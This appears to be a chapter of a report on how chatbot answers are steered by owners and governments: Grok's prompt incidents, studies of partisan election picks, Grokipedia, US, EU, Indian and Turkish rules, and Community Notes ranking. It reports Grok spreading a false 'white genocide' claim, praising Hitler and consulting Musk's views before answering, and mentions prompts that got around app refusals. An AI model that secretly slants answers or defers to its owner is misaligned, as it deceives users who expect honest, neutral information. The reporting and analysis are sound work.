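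On 14 May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. This is the false claim that white people there are victims of a campaign of extermination. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked Grok for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about white farmers. These replies stopped after a few hours, and many were deleted.

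xAI answered questions about the incident only after more than a day. It announced that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that, by xAI's account, the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person responsible. Musk, who was born in South Africa, often shares similar claims, but no public evidence shows that he ordered the change.

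xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to hire a team to monitor answers around the clock. If its explanations are true, the main weakness in both incidents was that one employee could change what Grok told everyone on X. The danger of abuse by an owner is then only part of the problem, since the same access could serve a disgruntled engineer or someone whom a foreign government had bribed.

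### The July outputs and the searches for Musk's views

In early July, xAI changed Grok's prompt again, instructing it to assume that some information from the media was biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

A separate update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot's replies on X after 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, although some replies came without such prompting. Days later, the company apologised and blamed old instructions that the update had reintroduced by mistake.

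xAI had removed and restored individual lines of the instructions to find out which ones caused the trouble. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of a post and to reply like a human. None of them mentioned Jews or Hitler. By xAI's account, they made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its other values and copy whatever hatred was already in the thread. A few lines about style had thus produced political content that the company had to withdraw.

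Within days, users also found that the new Grok 4 model sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that in one answer about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk's views. In *Grok* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison describes asking the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in that conflict. The model's written reasoning, which the app displays, showed that it looked up Musk's position before it answered "Israel".

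Grok readily repeated its system prompt when asked, and Willison found no instruction in it to consult Musk. He guessed that the model had inferred from its maker's name that Musk's opinion mattered. When he asked whom "one" should support, Grok searched more widely and compared arguments from both sides. In another user's test, it searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, four days after Willison's post, and added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on Musk's beliefs. Nobody may have intended the searches, but they gave the owner's opinions a special place in answers to paying customers. An investigator who looked only for an order from Musk would have missed this.

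### How far the instructions moved Grok's politics

Other changes followed Musk's wishes more closely. In the summer of 2025, Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and Grok then named low fertility rates, one of Musk's regular concerns. *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), from the public radio programme Here & Now, describes the exchange.

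To measure the wider effect, *The New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. It tested Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the *Times*, as quoted by FlowingData (2025).

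Grok's answers did not initially match Musk's politics. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*, tests that the researcher David Rozado presented in early 2024 placed Grok left of centre, as they did most of the 24 models. As late as November 2025, the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok recommended voting Democrat when users showed it sample ballots.

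These results suggest that an owner can change one answer quickly but will find it much harder to give a model a consistent new outlook through its system prompt. The prompt is a short text added to a model trained on an enormous amount of other writing. Post-training gives a developer more thorough control.

### One owner for the network, the chatbot and the encyclopedia

xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought xAI in February 2026. On X, a user who doubts a post can tag Grok beneath it and ask whether it is true, and usually gets a public reply within seconds. Musk's companies therefore control the ranking that decides who sees the post, the model that judges it, and one of the places the model searches for evidence. They can also restrict access. At times of high demand, only paying subscribers get replies, according to *Fact-check?* (2026).

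Unlike ordinary chatbot answers, Grok's replies on X are visible to everyone reading the thread, so they could help create common knowledge. But *Fact-check?* cites an analysis of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, which found that its answers often reached only small audiences. The posts people asked about also overlapped little with those that receive Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate.

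People still use the service heavily. *Fact-check?* describes another study, which counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and the rival bot Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Researchers compared Grok-3's verdicts on 188 posts with those of three professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. *Asking Grok* (2026) cites a slightly lower figure for Grok, about 54%, from work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand.

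The professionals disagreed with each other almost as often as Grok disagreed with them, so many of the posts must have been hard to judge. The 57.9% agreement therefore does not mean that Grok was wrong about the other 42%. An average over 188 posts is also little help in detecting steering, because an owner could change Grok's verdicts on one or two subjects without noticeably affecting the average.

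Grok was less accurate than the best models on questions about voting, as was Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) rated 66% of Grok 4.3's answers accurate and complete, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 64% for Sonnet 4.6.

### Grokipedia

xAI added an encyclopedia on 27 October 2025. Volunteers write Wikipedia and argue over changes on public pages, whereas Grok produces Grokipedia's articles. Readers could suggest corrections, but Grok decided whether to accept them. Even that arrangement may have ended. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, cite a Lawfare article by DiResta and Robertson whose headline states that Grokipedia stopped reviewing edits in April and told nobody.

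Much of Grokipedia's text comes from Wikipedia, whose licence allows copying with credit. *What did Elon change?* (2025), the first full-scale comparison of the two, found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles it collected carried this licence. Those articles were on average 90% similar to the Wikipedia originals. The two encyclopedias shared 57 of their 100 most-cited websites. Grokipedia's articles were much longer and cited twice as many sources, with more academic, government and user-generated material and less news.

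Grokipedia had a smaller share of sources rated reliable than English Wikipedia, and a larger share rated unreliable. It cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither. These are tiny numbers for an encyclopedia of its size. The reliability ratings came partly from Wikipedia's editors, whose judgment Musk disputes, so people who share his view of Wikipedia are unlikely to accept them.

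The changes seem to be concentrated in politics. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews earlier studies which found that the two encyclopedias differed most on political and controversial subjects, and that Grokipedia's use of unreliable sources also rose on those subjects. One study found that both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. The two studies of political ideology had small samples, of 6 and 395 pairs of articles.

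An owner who wants to influence an encyclopedia can therefore leave most of its articles unchanged. Thousands of accurate articles on chemistry or rivers, copied from volunteers' work, may even make readers more willing to trust the few political articles that differ from the volunteers' versions.

Grokipedia could also affect people who never visit it, if other companies' chatbots cite it. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited it nine times in answer to more than a dozen questions, mainly on obscure subjects. That shows a rival's chatbot can cite Grokipedia, but not how often this happens. A rival company can remove Grokipedia from its search tool much more easily than it can remove Chinese state news from its training text, because Grokipedia's articles are all on one site.

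### The October 2026 election study

Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, TechCrunch reported on a study by Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. The researchers asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

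The researchers tested the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers' software send text to a model. The consumer apps add their own instructions, filters and memory of earlier conversations. The researchers also told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. When they asked the ChatGPT and Grok apps the same question, both declined to choose. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts got around the apps' refusals and produced largely the same recommendations.

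A forced choice also doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A model with a very slight preference for the Democrat in 97 out of 100 races would choose the Democrat 97 times, just as a committed partisan would.

A test in real accounts supports OpenAI on this point. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races and sent questions through their accounts in the last days of the campaign. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

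About a week after the election, the researchers asked ChatGPT whom people should have voted for. It named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of the candidates it named were Democrats. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should* (2026) reports that 78% of the answers to such questions before the election cited Democracy Works, OpenAI's official source of voting information, but none did afterwards. The change in the questions' wording may account for some of this, but the fact that the source disappeared from every answer suggests that a company can quickly change what its app relies on.

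Apps and APIs do not always behave so differently. Anthropic raised a similar objection when a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, found errors in Claude's answers about voting procedures. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), the nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API with the web version and found similar results. The difference probably matters most when an app has special instructions to refuse a request.

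### What the study can show about intent

Parikh found that Grok searched more often for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more often for their positions on healthcare and abortion. X appeared in 41% of Grok's answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content partnerships with the last three, so a commercial deal could also affect which sources an answer uses.

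At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated the test on 30 races with web search disabled:

| Model | With search, nearly 500 races | Without search, 30 races |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Republican in 92% of answers | 27 refusals, 3 Democrats |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Democrat in 97% of answers | 24 Democrats, 1 Republican, 5 refusals |

Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was in its parameters, while Grok's depended on its searches. The evidence about GPT is fairly good. Without search, it declined to choose in five races and picked the Democrat in 24 of the other 25. The conclusion about Grok is plausible but rests on only three choices, because refusals don't show whether a model leans one way.

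Neither result shows that anyone intended the lean. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (roughly 900 English words) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. These could contain a political instruction, or only directions for using the search tool. Grok's developer did not comment. Musk has a motive, since he gave more than $445 million to political groups in the 2026 election cycle, mostly to help Republicans. But OpenAI's model had an even more lopsided record, and no comparable evidence suggests that its owners wanted one.

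Grok's behaviour also does not fit a simple order to favour Republicans, because it was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal. In Japan, searching X had the opposite effect and strengthened Grok's recommendations of left-leaning parties, according to Stanford APARC. Miyazaki and Hall found this by giving five models profiles of invented voters and comparing a version of Grok that could search only the web with one that could also search X. The content available on a subject can therefore produce a strong political lean without anyone at the company choosing its direction.

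Better evidence of intent would be the hidden text, internal messages about it, or a test that changed only one instruction. The *Times* could approximate that test because xAI had published its old prompts.

### Can an owner steer answers at will?

The incidents of 2025 can be read as proof that owners can make a chatbot promote whatever they like, or as proof that such attempts fail, because users noticed them within hours or days and could go elsewhere. The *Platformer* column, whose author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, quotes the writer Max Read, who argues that Musk's interference may even defeat its purpose because people who see that someone controls an AI system may come to distrust it as they would a partisan newspaper.

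Users noticed the May change because it put South Africa into answers about baseball. If Grok had raised the claim only when people asked about South African farmers, the change might have lasted much longer. The known cases are mostly clumsy ones, so we cannot tell from them how often owners steer answers successfully.

A subtle change is also hard to prove statistically. Suppose an owner raises the share of political answers that favour one party from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1,600 independent answers from before the change and another 1,600 from after it. Few people save such a sample in advance, and the researcher would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new model or different news.

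Published prompts help, but outsiders have to trust that the model receives no other instructions. According to xAI, old instructions reached Grok in July through another part of its software. Grok's displayed reasoning also helped by exposing its searches for Musk's views, but a company can choose not to display that reasoning.

Users have alternatives to Grok, and far fewer Americans use it than ChatGPT or Gemini. David Rand, a professor at Cornell, advises people to ask several models the same question and compare the answers. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), he suggests asking a model why its answer differs from the others. These checks would reveal many slants to someone willing to make the effort.

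But people may use the choice to find answers they like. The people who asked Grok to check posts on X leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. If users sort themselves this way, Musk could slant Grok's answers to the right without losing many customers, because the people most likely to object would already be using another chatbot. This sorting would limit his influence over the whole country but leave him considerable influence over the users who stay. None of these studies followed Grok's users to see whether the changes altered their beliefs.

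## Government rules on neutral and truthful AI outside China

Unlike an owner such as Elon Musk, a government usually has to act through the companies that run chatbots, and it can use four kinds of rule. A disclosure rule requires a company to reveal how it shapes answers. A procurement condition applies only to what the government buys. A risk duty requires a company to look for and reduce harms its service might cause, usually by means it chooses. A content command specifies which answers a company must or must not give, as China's rules do. Content commands come closest to enforcing an orthodoxy, but the other kinds can have a similar effect if officials decide what counts as honest, neutral or harmful.

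### The order against "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, is mainly a procurement condition. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the order's full text, lets federal agencies buy only LLMs developed in line with two principles:

- Truth-seeking: the model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
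- Ideological neutrality: the model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order binds agencies. It applies to companies only through their contracts, and new contracts must require compliance. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

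The text also lets a vendor disclose ideological judgments by showing the agency its system prompt, specifications or test results, usually without having to hand over the model's weights. It is unclear whether an openly partisan model could pass, because disclosure would satisfy the sentence about hidden judgments but would not make the model the neutral tool that the same principle requires.

Trump wanted the order to influence the wider market. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him encouraging "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology". Whether the order affects the answers the public gets depends partly on where a vendor makes its changes. A vendor can easily write a separate system prompt for agencies without changing the chatbot for anyone else. Training a separate model is expensive, so a vendor that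 changed its post-training to satisfy the government might give the same model to all its customers.

### How agencies judge compliance

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They must also give their own staff a way to report such answers.

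For some uses, such as a public-facing chatbot, an agency may also request system prompts, details of filters and post-training, and results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of prompts on political subjects. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with any government other than the US federal one, which would include those of China, the EU and Colorado. The Oversight Board wants companies to publish similar information, but here only the agency would see it.

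The guidance sets no pass mark. Each American agency makes its own judgment from the vendor's documents and users' complaints, whereas China's standard specifies how many test answers must be acceptable. Agencies may also request bias tests but need not obtain them, although the Washington Examiner's report *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* makes the system sound stricter. In *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

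The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has drafted a more demanding contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to meet the principles and let the government evaluate their systems. It also restored DEI, which Vought's guidance had left out, as the named example of a dogma.

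A second draft in June removed the words "commercial efforts", so contractors would have to ensure compliance. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out that a contractor might have to answer for a model developer that has no government contract and may not know it is supporting one. But Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft also added protections for contractors. The government would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause, and there would be a cap on what the contractor owed for removing the system.

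### Evidence of slant and the constitutional objection

The order gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements, and a third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first example matches the behaviour of Google's Gemini in February 2024. Google then apologised and stopped the tool from generating pictures of people. Two of the examples concern images, although the order defines LLMs as models that produce language.

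Supporters can find better evidence in systematic tests, such as Rozado's comparison of models and Parikh's results for GPT. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans rate models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models.

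These studies suggest that the complaint has some basis, but the ratings measure only how answers look to readers. The order forbids only judgments that developers encode intentionally, and none of the studies shows that a developer intended the slant.

Critics object that the order takes sides. It names only one dogma, DEI, and its definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An official who took that definition literally might suspect a model that accurately summarised research on unconscious bias. The order has no such list for ideas that the administration favours. If the government refused to buy products because they treat certain claims as credible, that would meet part of the definition of an orthodoxy, since exclusion from the federal market is a penalty for a large vendor.

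The First Amendment gives the government more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. An agency that wants a tool to summarise tax cases does not have to pay for one that adds political commentary. But in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule governed what they said outside the funded programme. A challenge to the order would be stronger if the order made companies change their public chatbots than if it affected only the version that agencies use.

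### The FTC's theory of deception

The order says that government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed treating some slanted answers from AI models in that marketplace as deception. The FTC released a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July and gave the public until the end of the month to comment.

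The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is material, meaning that it could affect a consumer's decision, and is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. Under the draft's reasoning, people expect AI systems to be accurate unless told otherwise, because companies market them as accurate and useful. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a company may break the law if it deliberately steers answers towards some other goal without adequate disclosure. Its reason could be ideology, political pressure or avoiding liability under a state law.

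Suppose a user asks which women signed the Declaration of Independence, and the model invents a name, although no women signed it. If the model made the mistake because it predicts badly, the FTC would generally treat it as a technical limitation. If the developer secretly trained the model to add women to make history seem fairer, the FTC could call the same answer deceptive. The answer would probably be lawful if the app displayed a prominent notice that it rewrites history to include more women, but a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

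The draft is therefore formally a disclosure rule, but it can also affect content. A company unsure how prominent its notice must be could avoid the risk by giving answers the commission is unlikely to question.

There is too little evidence about consumers to support the theory. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* quotes a claim in the draft that people accept AI answers without checking further more than 90% of the time. People might accept a recipe unchecked and still doubt an answer about abortion, so the figure does not establish what they expect from political answers. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) notes that all but one of the draft's examples are hypothetical, and that the real one involved ordinary misleading advertising about what an AI tool could do. Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) contrasts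 this with the Oversight Board's measured finding about criticism of restrictive governments.

The theory could still be useful against owners who secretly slant their products. It would cover a developer that advertised a chatbot as objective but told it to protect the owner's reputation, as Grok's prompt briefly did in February 2025. It might even cover a company that quietly changed its answers because the White House complained. But the FTC would choose which cases to bring. Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the remaining members approved the draft 2–0. In the FTC's announcement (2026), Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote that comments would help produce a policy advancing the president's goal of American dominance in AI.

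### State laws and the public comments

The draft also targets state laws. In December 2025, Trump directed the FTC to address those that require companies to alter "truthful outputs". The draft's main example is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its original rules. The state passed a revised law in May 2026, and the FTC argues that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, had argued in March that Section 5 does not expressly override any state law, and that states may regulate deception unless the state and federal laws cannot stand together.

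The ACLU's *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026) separates speech from conduct. The ACLU argues that a developer makes editorial choices like a newspaper's when it decides its chatbot's tone, sources and subjects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court similarly treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to promote, and it rejected government efforts to balance private speech. But a model that ranks job applicants or tenants is part of a decision about a person, and states may ban discrimination in that decision.

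The ACLU adds that correcting a bias can make a system more accurate. It cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over equally suitable women because men applied for jobs more aggressively. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center likewise rejects the idea that removing bias deceives consumers.

The ACLU doubts that requiring disclosure would avoid the constitutional problem. Courts have blocked laws that made platforms explain their policies on contentious subjects, and requiring a notice strong enough to "shift consumer expectations" is vague and leaves the FTC a lot of discretion. But the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. If a company promises neutral answers while hiding instructions to favour a party, the FTC could punish the false promise without deciding which party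 deserves support. The Supreme Court has not settled whether a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech.

Defining accuracy is a harder problem. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the draft misunderstands how developers build these systems. Post-training always steers a model, so developers have no neutral setting to return to. The FTC can check whether a date is right, but not whether a summary of the case for immigration is the accurate one.

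The record listed 40 comments by 20 July, and many organisations filed on the last day. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other groups ask the FTC to withdraw the draft. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) make the same request on behalf of the digital rights group EFF in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, arguing that government must not become the arbiter of truth.

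Opinion did not divide neatly by party. The libertarian Cato Institute shares the FTC's concern that state laws restrict speech, but wants the agency to use its power sparingly. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues goals they would not expect, but objects that other parts of the draft depart from the FTC's usual analysis.

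The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Even a final statement would not create a new offence. The campaign group Free Press (2026) points out that the agency would still have to show in each case that a company made a material and misleading claim. But an investigation can be costly long before then, so companies may respond to the draft without waiting for a case.

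### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has instead imposed a duty to manage risks. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. This category, part of the DSA's strictest tier, covers services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT reported 159 million and is the first chatbot in the tier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the compliance deadline as the end of December, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives it as January 2027.

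The legal question was whether a service that writes its own answers is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that the law should look at what the service does for its users. The DSA's definition supports that argument because it covers services that search the web in response to a query and return results "in any format". The definition fits less well when ChatGPT answers from its parameters without searching.

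OpenAI must now assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public health, elections and "civic discourse". It must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, publish reports and give approved researchers access to data. A serious breach can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

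The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that companies offering generative AI base answers about voting on official sources where possible, warn users about errors, and test their systems for weaknesses before a vote. Giving the wrong polling date would clearly be a problem under this approach, but an unflattering but lawful answer about a candidate would be much harder to classify because the Digital Services Act doesn't define "civic discourse".

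Defenders argue that these duties protect speech. Companies have to consider rights including freedom of expression and media pluralism, so if ChatGPT began leaving out lawful criticism of a government, OpenAI would have to assess that omission as a risk. Audits and researcher access could also expose changes that users cannot see. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and barriers to researchers, not for leaving up an opinion.

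Opponents, including the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee, argue that large fines and vaguely defined risks make companies remove lawful political speech. This can happen without an order from the Commission, because a company may choose cautious answers to avoid a dispute. It is also reasonable to fear that officials could use the law for political ends. In August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Trump on X, the commissioner Thierry Breton published a letter reminding Musk of his DSA duties and warning about harmful content. The Commission later distanced itself from the letter.

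The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the European Commission less direct control than China's rules give the Chinese government. In a declared crisis, the Commission can require large services to act, but the company still chooses the measures. The main danger is that companies could gradually learn from guidelines and repeated requests which lawful answers regulators dislike.

### Political pressure in India and Turkey

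In February 2024 an Indian user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of pursuing policies that some experts called fascist. A minister publicly claimed that the answer broke Indian law, and Google responded that Gemini was not always reliable on political subjects. On 1 March the technology ministry advised platforms to get government permission before releasing "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models in India and to label those models. It also advised them to prevent bias and threats to elections.

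Startups and lawyers objected, and within two weeks the ministry dropped the permission requirement but kept the labels. The advisory's legal force was doubtful throughout. That month Google announced that Gemini would decline many questions about elections in India, as part of a wider policy. The advisory may have encouraged this, but Google had planned such limits before the dispute.

Turkey has restricted AI output by direct order. In July 2025, the same week Grok produced antisemitic posts, it also produced vulgar insults about President Erdoğan and about Atatürk, the republic's founder. Prosecutors opened an investigation, and an Ankara court ordered about 50 posts blocked. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. The order applied to specific posts and not to the model, but a company that wants to avoid further orders has a reason to filter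 all criticism of Erdoğan, even polite criticism.

### Who decides, and who can object

| Rule | Main type | Who judges truth, neutrality or harm | Where a company can challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order | Procurement condition, with disclosure | The agency that buys the model | A contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims |
| FTC draft | Disclosure, with pressure on content | The FTC, case by case | The federal courts |
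| DSA | Risk duty, with disclosure | The company first, then auditors and the Commission | The EU's General Court, then its Court of Justice |
| India's advisory | Labels; at first also permission and limits on content | The technology ministry | India's higher courts |
| Turkey's order | Command about content | Prosecutors and a criminal judge | Another criminal judge, then the Constitutional Court |

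Companies can lose in court, as Zalando and Amazon both did in 2025 after challenging their places in the DSA's strictest tier. They may also choose not to sue if they depend on the government for contracts or licences. But a court can still make an official give reasons, while a minister who phones a company does not have to give any.

Users have fewer ways to contest a slanted chatbot. Trump's order gives outsiders no enforceable rights, so a citizen who thinks an agency's chatbot has become slanted cannot sue under it. In Europe, a researcher could use the DSA's data access to look for a slant, but an ordinary user may not know there is one to contest.

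Rival chatbots offer some protection if the rule does not cover them. ChatGPT is so far the only chatbot in the EU's strictest tier, so a user who finds its answers on elections too cautious can try a smaller service, though that service will not face the same audits. The FTC's theory, however, would apply to every company that sells AI to American consumers. If the commission adopted a narrow view of accuracy, it could pressure all of them at once, which would be an economy of scale in Edmond's sense.

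## AI systems that check, rank and coordinate claims

Under bridging-based ranking, a platform publishes a correction only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so that no official or owner decides which claims are accurate. The best-known example is Community Notes, the correction system on Elon Musk's network X. AI systems now write most of the notes that X displays. Some researchers want to extend the idea to the rest of the web, which raises questions about who may take part. Similar questions arise for AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf.

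### Who writes, rates and ranks the notes

X's Community Notes programme began in January 2021 as a small pilot called Birdwatch, and notes have appeared beneath posts since late 2022. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading proposes a short note, usually with a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's software uses these ratings to decide whether to display the note to everyone, reject it or wait for more ratings.

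Since September 2025, developers have also been able to enter AI writers in Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the team that runs the programme, describes this system. People and AI systems write notes but only people rate them, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De, Revel and colleagues, 2025) had proposed. X runs the algorithm, sets its thresholds and decides who may contribute. It also publishes the code, the notes and the ratings.

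Like Grok's public replies, a displayed note can create common knowledge. It can also cost the post's author money. In October 2023 Musk announced that authors would receive no share of advertising revenue from posts with a displayed note.

### How the ranking works

*Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the forum GreaterWrong, describes the basic model. Ratings count as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the software looks for the numbers that best reproduce them:

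predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater intercept measures how generously a person rates notes in general. The viewpoints are positions on a scale, which the software infers from who tends to agree with whom, without asking anyone about politics. The note intercept is the approval that remains after accounting for viewpoint, and it determines whether the note appears.

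Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, every rater intercept is zero, and two equal groups of raters have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Everyone rates note A helpful, while only the +1 group rates note B helpful. With i for the note's intercept and v for its viewpoint, the ratings give:

| | +1 group | −1 group | Intercept (i) | Viewpoint (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.2 + i + v = 1 | 0.2 + i − v = 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
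| Note B | 0.2 + i + v = 1 | 0.2 + i − v = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.40, only note A appears. If X lowered the threshold to 0.25, both notes would appear without anyone changing a rating.

If the −1 group leaves X, the remaining ratings show only that i and v add up to 0.8 for both notes, so the model can't tell the notes apart. If the +1 group left instead, note B would look unpopular with everyone. Either way, one group's opinion would be mistaken for agreement between the two groups.

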